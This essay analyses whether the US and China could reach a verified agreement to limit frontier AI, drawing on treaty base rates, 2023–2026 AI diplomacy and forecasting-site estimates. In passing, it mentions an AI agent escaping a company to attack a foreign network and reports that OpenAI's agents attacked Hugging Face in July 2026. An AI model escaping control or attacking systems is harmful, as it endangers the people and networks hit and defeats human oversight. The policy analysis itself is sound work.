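Heritable gene editing, which makes changes to an embryo's DNA that its descendants would inherit, is a harder test because parents might pay to spare their children a disease. By 2020 at least 70 countries prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui had started one, and twin girls were born. After a journalist found records of the trial, He announced the births himself. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The taboo has mostly held since, but in 2025 several American start-ups were raising money to develop embryo editing.

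Norms like these work best when a violator wants recognition, as He Jiankui did, and when one violation does limited harm. Neither condition is likely to hold when a government secretly builds superintelligence.

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas thinks people underestimate how often restraint succeeds. His essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) lists technologies that governments or companies delayed or abandoned. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust", and a treaty helped end weather modification in war. Nobody built the 10-gigaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller wanted. States considered or began 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes, and most ended without a bomb. Maas argues that people remember failed arms control better than weapons that were never built. People may also assume afterwards that an abandoned technology could never have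 worked.

Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of restraint and says many need much more analysis. Some look weak. For example, he attributes the decline of early electric cars to people seeing petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring, but poor batteries are at least as good an explanation.

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses a stricter test. It looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but gave it up out of concern for harms that would not fall directly on them. A clinic that refused to edit embryos for rich clients might pass, but a state that dropped a nuclear programme because it cost too much would not. A government that gave up superintelligence for fear of losing control of it would need less self-denial than the test requires,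 because the harm would fall on the government too.

Maas himself doubts that the history transfers well. Past restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop with no profitable uses along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. In 2022 he thought these features were absent or weaker for AI. AI certainly has profitable uses during development now, since companies sell each generation of models while they build the next.

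### What the statistics show

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, tried to measure how well treaties work in general. They screened 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative studies of treaties among more than two countries. The 82 studies that reported enough detail to combine gave 199 estimates covering 53 treaties.

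Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including an association with more child labour. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for ignoring them.

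Outside trade and finance, the only design choice associated with better results was enforcement, meaning penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Results tended to be worse when more countries negotiated, perhaps because each compromise weakened the text.

This seems to support a small agreement with real penalties over a large one with reporting duties. But the method has several weaknesses, and they affect security treaties most. To compare outcomes as different as tariffs and child deaths, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic:

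Z = estimated effect ÷ standard error

The standard error measures how uncertain an estimate is. Suppose two studies both find that a treaty cut pollution by 10%. If one has a standard error of 10 percentage points, its Z is 1, which is too low to rule out chance. If the other has a standard error of 2.5 points, its Z is 4, which is strong evidence of an effect, even though the estimated effect is the same. The standard error usually shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so the second study would need about sixteen times as much data as the first.

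Trade researchers often have much more data than researchers who study other treaties, because they can compare every pair of countries. With 190 countries there are 17,955 pairs. Trade treaties may therefore look more effective partly because they are easier to study. Failing to find an effect also doesn't show that there was none, and Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that researchers may have studied some treaties too little.

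A deeper problem is that countries choose which treaties to join. A treaty can look more effective than it is if governments sign because they already meant to comply, or harmful if they sign to hide their abuses. The finding about enforcement has the same weakness, because states may accept penalties mainly when they expect to obey. Where every country has joined, as with the ozone treaty, there are no non-members to compare with.

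The sample is also small and unusual. The 53 treaties are about 0.02% of the more than 250,000 in existence, and researchers could study them because suitable data existed. The published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, shows that the project grew out of public health. The review excluded agreements between only two countries, including the American and Soviet missile treaties, the closest precedents for a US–China deal on AI. Co-author Mathieu Poirier told Nautilus that nobody had applied such methods to treaties before, so there is no similar review to check the results against.

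### How often hard agreements have lasted

A more direct approach is to list agreements that restricted a technology of high military or economic value and see how they did. In the next table, "leaders bound" means that the countries most advanced in the technology accepted the limits themselves. "Verified" means that members had an agreed way to check one another beyond trusting each other's reports. An agreement "held" if it was still in force after 20 years and no leading power had broken it on a large scale. The last column covers only businesses that sold to civilian customers.

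| Agreement | Leaders bound | Verified | Held 20 years | Ended a profitable business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Yes | No | No, expired in 1936 | No |
| Geneva Protocol on gas and germ warfare, 1925 | No, the US joined in 1975 | No | No, Italy used gas in 1935 | No |
| Partial nuclear test ban, 1963 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
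| NPT, 1968 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Yes | Yes, by satellite | Yes, until 2002 | No |
| Ban on weather warfare, 1977 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Yes | Yes, loosely | Yes | Yes |
| Intermediate-range missile treaty, 1987 | Yes | Yes | Yes, until 2019 | No |
| START I, 1991 | Yes | Yes | No, expired after 15 years | No |
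| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Yes | Yes | Yes, with violations | No |
| Landmine ban, 1997 | No | Weakly | Yes | No |
| Kyoto Protocol on climate, 1997 | No | Yes | No, its limits ended in 2020 | No |
| New START, 2010 | Yes | Yes | No, expired after 15 years | No |

The success rate falls quickly as the tests get stricter. The right-hand column of the next table adds five attempts that never became working treaties: the disarmament conference of 1932, the Baruch Plan, the full nuclear test ban of 1996, the inspection protocol for biological weapons and the UN treaty on human cloning.

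| Test, each added to those above it | 15 agreements | 20, with failed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Held for 20 years | 9 (60%) | 45% |
| Bound the leading powers | 7 (47%) | 35% |
| Verified | 4 (27%) | 20% |
| Ended a profitable business | 1 (7%) | 5% |

Strong coordination on AI would have to pass the first three tests, though it might not need a full 20 years. Whether it would need to pass the fourth is debatable. A halt would let companies keep selling their existing models, but it would end the business of building better ones, and their value to investors largely depends on that business.

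The 7% figure is less reliable than it looks. Only the Montreal and Kyoto protocols tried to restrict a large civilian business, so one could equally put the success rate at one in two. Two cases are far too few to support either figure. A list that included less valuable products, such as the toxic ship paint that governments banned in a 2001 treaty, would contain more successes.

Choosing which treaties to count, and how, also involves judgment. Weapons in orbit and artificial storms may never have been very useful, so the treaties banning them perhaps held because nobody wanted to break them. Removing both treaties would lower the share that held for 20 years from 60% to 54%. Keeping them but treating START I and New START as one regime with a 14-month gap would raise the share from 60% to 71%, because together they lasted more than 30 years.

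Hidden violations can make the record look better than it is. Someone filling in the table in 1988 could easily have marked the Biological Weapons Convention as a success, and other treaties in the table may also have been violated in secret. By Maas's argument, the record can also look worse than it is, because a list of treaties omits the weapons that states gave up without one.

The table can also help with the model of a pause, in which a regime has a constant yearly chance *c* of collapsing. Of the six agreements that bound the leading powers and were verified, four held for 20 years. If the yearly risk was constant:

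c = −ln(4/6) ÷ 20 ≈ 2% a year

That rate is closer to the 2.5% in the model's more optimistic case than to the 5% in the others (at 5%, only 37% of regimes would last 20 years). But an AI regime would probably be more fragile than these treaties, because better methods would keep making it easier to cheat. The estimate also covers only agreements that states had already reached, so it doesn't measure how likely the United States and China are to reach one.

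## AI diplomacy since 2023 and forecasts of a binding agreement

No government had accepted a binding international limit on AI training by the end of November 2026. The table lists the main steps since 2023, including letters and company pledges, because much of the pressure for restraint came from outside governments.

| Date | Step | Who agreed | Did it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | No |
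| May 2024 | Seoul safety commitments | 16 companies | No |
| September 2024 | Council of Europe convention on AI | The US, Britain, the EU and others signed; China did not | Yes, states that ratify it, but it has no training limit |
| November 2024 | Statement on nuclear decisions | US and China | No |
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | About 60 countries, including China but not the US | No |
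| August 2025 | UN scientific panel and dialogue | UN General Assembly | No |
| February 2026 | New Delhi declaration | More than 80 countries, including the US and China | No |
| June 2026 | Call for a joint, verified slowdown | Anthropic | No |
| July 2026 | *Pacing the Frontier* letter | Staff of AI companies | No |
| September 2026 | Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* | Anthropic, and OpenAI on one point | No |
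| September 2026 | Dialogue and incident channel | US and China | Only to talk and to set up the channel |
| September 2026 | White House accord | President Trump and six companies | No |
| October 2026 | Scientists' letter | Its signatories | No |
| November 2026 | Understanding on military AI | Trump and Xi | No, and nobody published a text |

### Declarations and pledges

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. The United States and China both agreed to its declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, but they committed only to further meetings and research.

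The Seoul commitments sound more like a limit than any of the other steps. The companies, including the Chinese developer now called Z.ai, promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. But each company chose its own thresholds, and nobody could punish a company for breaking its promise.

The Council of Europe's convention is a binding treaty that requires its parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. But it does not cover national defence or limit the size of the models companies can train.

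The UN's forty-member scientific panel reviews evidence about AI. Its mandate is to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can describe a danger but can't recommend a cap. The General Assembly also created a yearly dialogue on AI governance, and the first session is planned for Geneva in July 2026. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the United States and China as moving further apart that summer.

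Companies and their staff asked for more than governments did. In June 2026 Anthropic called for leading laboratories in several countries to slow down together, provided that each could verify what the others were doing. It released a stronger model five days later. A month later, company staff asked the US government for pacing tools in the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued that such a warning from people who build frontier models should get the attention of policymakers in both countries.

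Amodei's essay of 12 September proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. A company can admit evaluators without falling behind its rivals, but it would fall behind if it slowed down alone, so the other two proposals needed partners.

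The White House accord followed on 29 September. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it. The accord might still help a later treaty, because companies used to outside auditors would adjust to inspectors more easily.

### What Trump and Xi have agreed

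The first direct US–China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, produced no joint statement. The first shared position came that November, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) says that, after months of reported resistance, they agreed that humans, not AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes that this was a mutual declaration, not a formal agreement.

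Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December. At the White House in September they agreed on a dialogue about "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, and on a channel for reporting incidents. According to the White House fact sheet quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what either side would have to report.

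An incident channel could prevent a war that starts by mistake, for example if an AI agent escaped from an American company and attacked a Chinese network, and Beijing took this for an attack by the US government. The channel would not prevent the escape. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the US and China to also use their dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Shared tests are useful for any later limit that depends on what a model can do, but neither side promised to withhold a model that fails them.

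The next meeting was in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The following day, Bessent said on television that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

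Taken literally, this covers far more than the Lima declaration, which concerned only nuclear weapons. It also has weaker official backing, because no written statement released after the talks mentions it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Nobody has defined a "major" military action or what counts as human involvement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendation. A person who took only a few seconds to approve each target the software suggested would satisfy Bessent's wording.

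Trump also said on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for a president who had firmly opposed regulation, and says he gave no details of what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. They could be anything from a hotline to a limit on training.

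The leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, were due to meet in Miami in December 2026. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the United States planned to press the other members not to create any new bodies to oversee AI. In July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) had already reported, citing unnamed sources, that Washington was cutting down the G20's agenda. A fourth meeting between Trump and Xi was expected at the summit. Any result from Miami was therefore more likely to be a text on the guardrails than a decision by all the members.

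### Objections in Washington and Beijing

The US government objects most strongly to control by other countries. Trump told APEC leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control and stifle SI", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump also fears losing a lead over China. On the morning of that summit, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

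These objections don't rule out every kind of agreement. Trump announced the guardrails as something for "the two of us", and a deal between two governments is not global governance. MIRI's draft treaty, which has a two-member council where each member holds a veto, would suit a preference for bilateral deals better than a UN agency would. But the draft also requires foreign inspectors in American data centres and a technical agency with power over American companies. Given his APEC speech, it is hard to imagine Trump accepting either.

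Trump's claim in September that China also wanted to leave AI alone is doubtful. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported on the same day that Xi had urged safeguards while Trump resisted them. Earlier in 2026, Xi had called for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems, and for AI to be "always under human control".

Xi has asked for control, though, not slower development. The Chinese government says it objects to exclusion. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. From that point of view, a cap introduced while American companies were ahead and American export rules kept the best chips out of China would make the exclusion permanent. Trump said on 20 November that he wanted China to get only "older chips" and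 could accept selling it none.

*Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), from a centre at Fudan University rather than the government, sets out a fuller Chinese case against a pause. It argues that outsiders can't see what a private data centre is training, that thousands of start-ups, laboratories and open-source groups work on AI, and that a pause would mostly raise barriers to new competitors. It also notes that Anthropic published its call three days after filing to sell shares to the public.

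The point about thousands of developers is weak for frontier training, which only a few organisations can afford. The article's more serious argument is that models would go through several generations while diplomats negotiated. The American and Soviet talks on intermediate-range missiles took six years, and the missiles changed little in that time. Outsiders can't refute the suspicion about Anthropic's motives, and Chinese officials who share it would probably want the United States to accept limits first.

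### What the public wants

In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI is developing too fast. This fits the finding that four in five want safety rules even if the rules slow development. According to KJZZ, the November elections also showed that voters of both parties opposed unlimited data centre growth.

The poll doesn't show that 64% would support a treaty. Someone may think AI is moving too fast because of jobs, electricity prices or children's schoolwork, and want domestic rules rather than Chinese inspectors in the United States. Respondents also didn't have to weigh a slowdown against the possibility that China would take the lead, which is the argument the president would make.

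Strong public support has failed to produce a freeze before. In November 1982 voters in eight American states approved referendums calling for a joint US–Soviet freeze on nuclear weapons. The two governments never agreed to one, although the freeze movement probably made it easier to win support for the missile treaty of 1987.

China's leaders face less pressure of this kind. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. People who answer online surveys in China are more urban and better educated than the general population, and they may be cautious about criticising a national priority. Still, if a treaty depended on public alarm in both countries, alarm would have to rise much more in China.

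### Forecasts of a treaty of any kind

Metaculus is a website that combines people's probability estimates for future events. In March 2024 it opened *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024), a question about a treaty that "controls or monitors AI development". A separate Metaculus question, *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*, asks whether both countries will have signed one. Each question has several deadlines. The table shows the combined forecasts on the dates for which copies exist.

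| Date of forecast | Party by 2030 | Party by 2035 | Party by 2040 | Signed by 2030 | Signed by 2035 | Signed by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 October 2024 | 20% | 30% | 37% | – | – | – |
| 26 December 2024 | – | – | – | 35% | 58% | 70% |
| 22 January 2025 | – | – | – | 35% | 59% | 71% |
| 4 July 2025 | 19% | 30% | 40% | – | – | – |
| 24 August 2025 | 17% | 26% | 36% | – | – | – |
| August–October 2025 | 16% | 25% | – | 26% | 40% | 50% |

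The higher numbers for signing make sense because a country can sign a treaty and never ratify it, as the United States did with the Kyoto Protocol.

The forecasts for 2030 fell, but a probability with a fixed deadline should fall as time passes and nothing happens. To remove this effect, the probability can be turned into an average yearly rate:

yearly rate = −ln(1 − probability) ÷ years left

In October 2024, the 20% chance of being party to a treaty by 2030 implied a rate of 4.3% a year. The 16% chance forecast about a year later implied 4.1%, so forecasters had hardly changed their minds. The implied annual rate for signing a treaty fell more, from 8.6% to about 7% in the forecasts for 2030 and from 8.7% to 5.5% in those for 2035. That looks like growing pessimism during Trump's first year back in office, but it may also be noise. Only 19 people had answered the signing question in January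 2025 and 26 later that year, so a few new forecasters could move the result.

Neither question is about a cap. A treaty requiring both governments to report large training runs to each other would plausibly count as monitoring AI development, but companies could keep building bigger models under it.

### Forecasts of a limit on frontier AI

There seems to be no series of forecasts for a binding cap that runs continuously from 2023 to 2026. *AI risk and policy forecasts from Metaculus and FLI* describes a 2023 workshop where professional forecasters considered ways to reduce the risk from misaligned AI, including a scenario in which a treaty capped training runs. The closest thing to a direct estimate is a 2026 Metaculus question on whether the US and China would "reach an agreement to limit frontier AI development before 2029".

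On Manifold, where people bet with play money, *Will there be an international moratorium* has stricter conditions. It requires a treaty or coordinated national policies that either stop training beyond a defined threshold or impose strict limits meant to prevent AGI, and the restriction must be binding or enforced. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) has no question about a treaty, but it covers action by a single government.

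| Event | Date of estimate | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and China agree to limit frontier AI development (Metaculus, 144 forecasters) | 4 June 2026 | Before 2029 | 9% |
| International moratorium on frontier AI, binding or enforced (Manifold) | 25 March 2026 | End of 2033 | 23% |
| US, UK or EU restricts the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds (Forecasting Research Institute) | May–June 2026 | 2028 | 25% |
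| The same | May–June 2026 | 2030 | 50% |
| The same | May–June 2026 | 2034 | 75% |

The experts thought it as likely as not that a government would block the release of a model by 2030. An agreement between the two rivals to limit all frontier development seemed much less likely, though the two forecasts have deadlines about a year apart. The US order of June 2026 that cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models didn't count as a restriction on release, because Anthropic had already released them.

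The 9% forecast works out to 3.7% a year and the 23% forecast to 3.4%. Both are close to the annual rate forecast in 2025 for being party to a treaty of any kind. This is odd because a limit should be harder to get than a treaty that only monitors. Forecasters may have become more hopeful by 2026, different people may have answered, or they may have counted informal deals. An "agreement" doesn't need Senate approval, and coordinated national policies can meet Manifold's conditions, so the pause that Harris expects after a disaster could meet them without any treaty.

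The 9% estimate is the most useful of these because the most people contributed to it. But it is out of date, because it predates the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, the September summit and the announcement of joint guardrails.

### What moves the estimates

A serious accident is the event that experts most often expect to change governments' minds. In the Council on Foreign Relations survey *How experts think AI will change the global balance of power*, more than 70% said that a binding treaty or a serious AI accident would make AI governance more coherent by 2035. Only 9% thought an accident would make little difference. Respondents were split on protests against AI, with 44% expecting more coherent governance and 35% expecting little effect.

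The Forecasting Research Institute's figures suggest how much a forecaster should expect from accidents. Its median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2035. Multiplying the two gives about 31% by 2035. Suppose an agreement has a 40% chance by then if the event happens and 10% if it doesn't. The total is:

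0.31 × 40% + 0.69 × 10% = 19%

Even if every such accident led to an agreement, the total would be only 38%. On these numbers, waiting for a disaster would more likely than not fail to produce an agreement by 2035, and the disaster itself would do harm. The kind of accident would also affect what gets regulated. The experts thought the most likely causes were cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure. A power cut caused by badly supervised software might lead to rules for power companies but not for frontier training.

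The incidents of 2026 fell below that threshold, but they seem to have had some effect. Within two months of OpenAI learning that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, its chief executive agreed with Amodei about pacing frontier AI development. Within three months, the two governments had agreed on an incident channel. Other causes also contributed, since Bessent's talks with China covered trade as well.

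The Metaculus deadline is 1 January 2029 and Trump's term ends on 20 January, so the 9% is in practice the chance that Trump agrees to a limit. The new Congress can hold hearings or pass domestic rules, and some members want far more. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called in November for Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. But the president negotiates with China, and two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve any treaty he signed. An agreement that skipped the Senate would be quicker to reach but easier to abandon. President Obama made the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran without a Senate vote, and Trump left it in 2018.

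Relations with China can raise or lower the estimate. In the Council on Foreign Relations survey, 53% of respondents expected a US–China conflict to fragment AI governance. A crisis over Taiwan, which could happen for reasons unrelated to AI, would probably end the dialogue. Trump's advisers are also divided. His commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, favours selling American chips to China, while Bessent takes a harder line.

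Timing could matter more than any single event. *How long will reaching a Risk Awareness Moment and CHARTS* examines how soon concern about extreme risks could become strong enough for an agreement on monitoring AI chips. The post gives a 75% probability that such an agreement would significantly delay transformative AI, provided an independent body could record risky training runs, punish unauthorised ones and limit the supply of compute. Because this estimate assumes a working regime, it is little guide to whether governments would become alarmed early enough to negotiate one. Even if they did, the talks could take years.

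### From a forecast to strong coordination

A forecaster in December 2026 could start with the 9% from June and adjust it for the time since then. At the same yearly rate, the chance of an agreement before 2029 would have fallen to about 7%.

The 7% estimate should then be adjusted for news. If the announcement of joint guardrails was three times as likely in a world where a limit follows as in one where it doesn't, and the speech against regulation was half as likely, the two together multiply the odds by 1.5 and raise the probability to about 10%. Someone who thinks the announcement was a remark made to fill a press conference might multiply by 1.1 instead and stay near 8%. The November news doesn't justify a large change until somebody publishes a text.

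An agreement to limit AI is also not yet strong coordination, which has to be verified and has to last. The historical base rate can supply those two numbers. Six of the eleven agreements that bound the leading powers were verified, or 55%. At the 2% yearly rate of collapse estimated from those six, 82% would survive for ten years. If the 3.7% yearly rate of reaching an agreement continued for ten years, the chance of one by mid-2036 would be about 31%. Then:

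chance of strong coordination = 31% × 55% × 82% = 14%

With a 5% yearly rate of collapse, it would be about 10%. The same calculation gives 3% to 4% for an agreement before 2029, using June's 9% forecast.

These numbers are rough. Some forecasters may have had a verified agreement in mind, in which case applying the 55% would count the same difficulty twice. Two governments that distrust each other might also refuse any limit without inspections, which would raise the 55%. But it could also be too high, because most of the verified treaties covered government weapons, while a halt would restrict some of the world's most valuable private companies. The most doubtful assumption is that the yearly rate stays constant for ten years. Fear of losing control could raise the rate as models improve, while better training methods and wider dependence on AI would make an agreement harder to enforce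 by the time governments wanted one.
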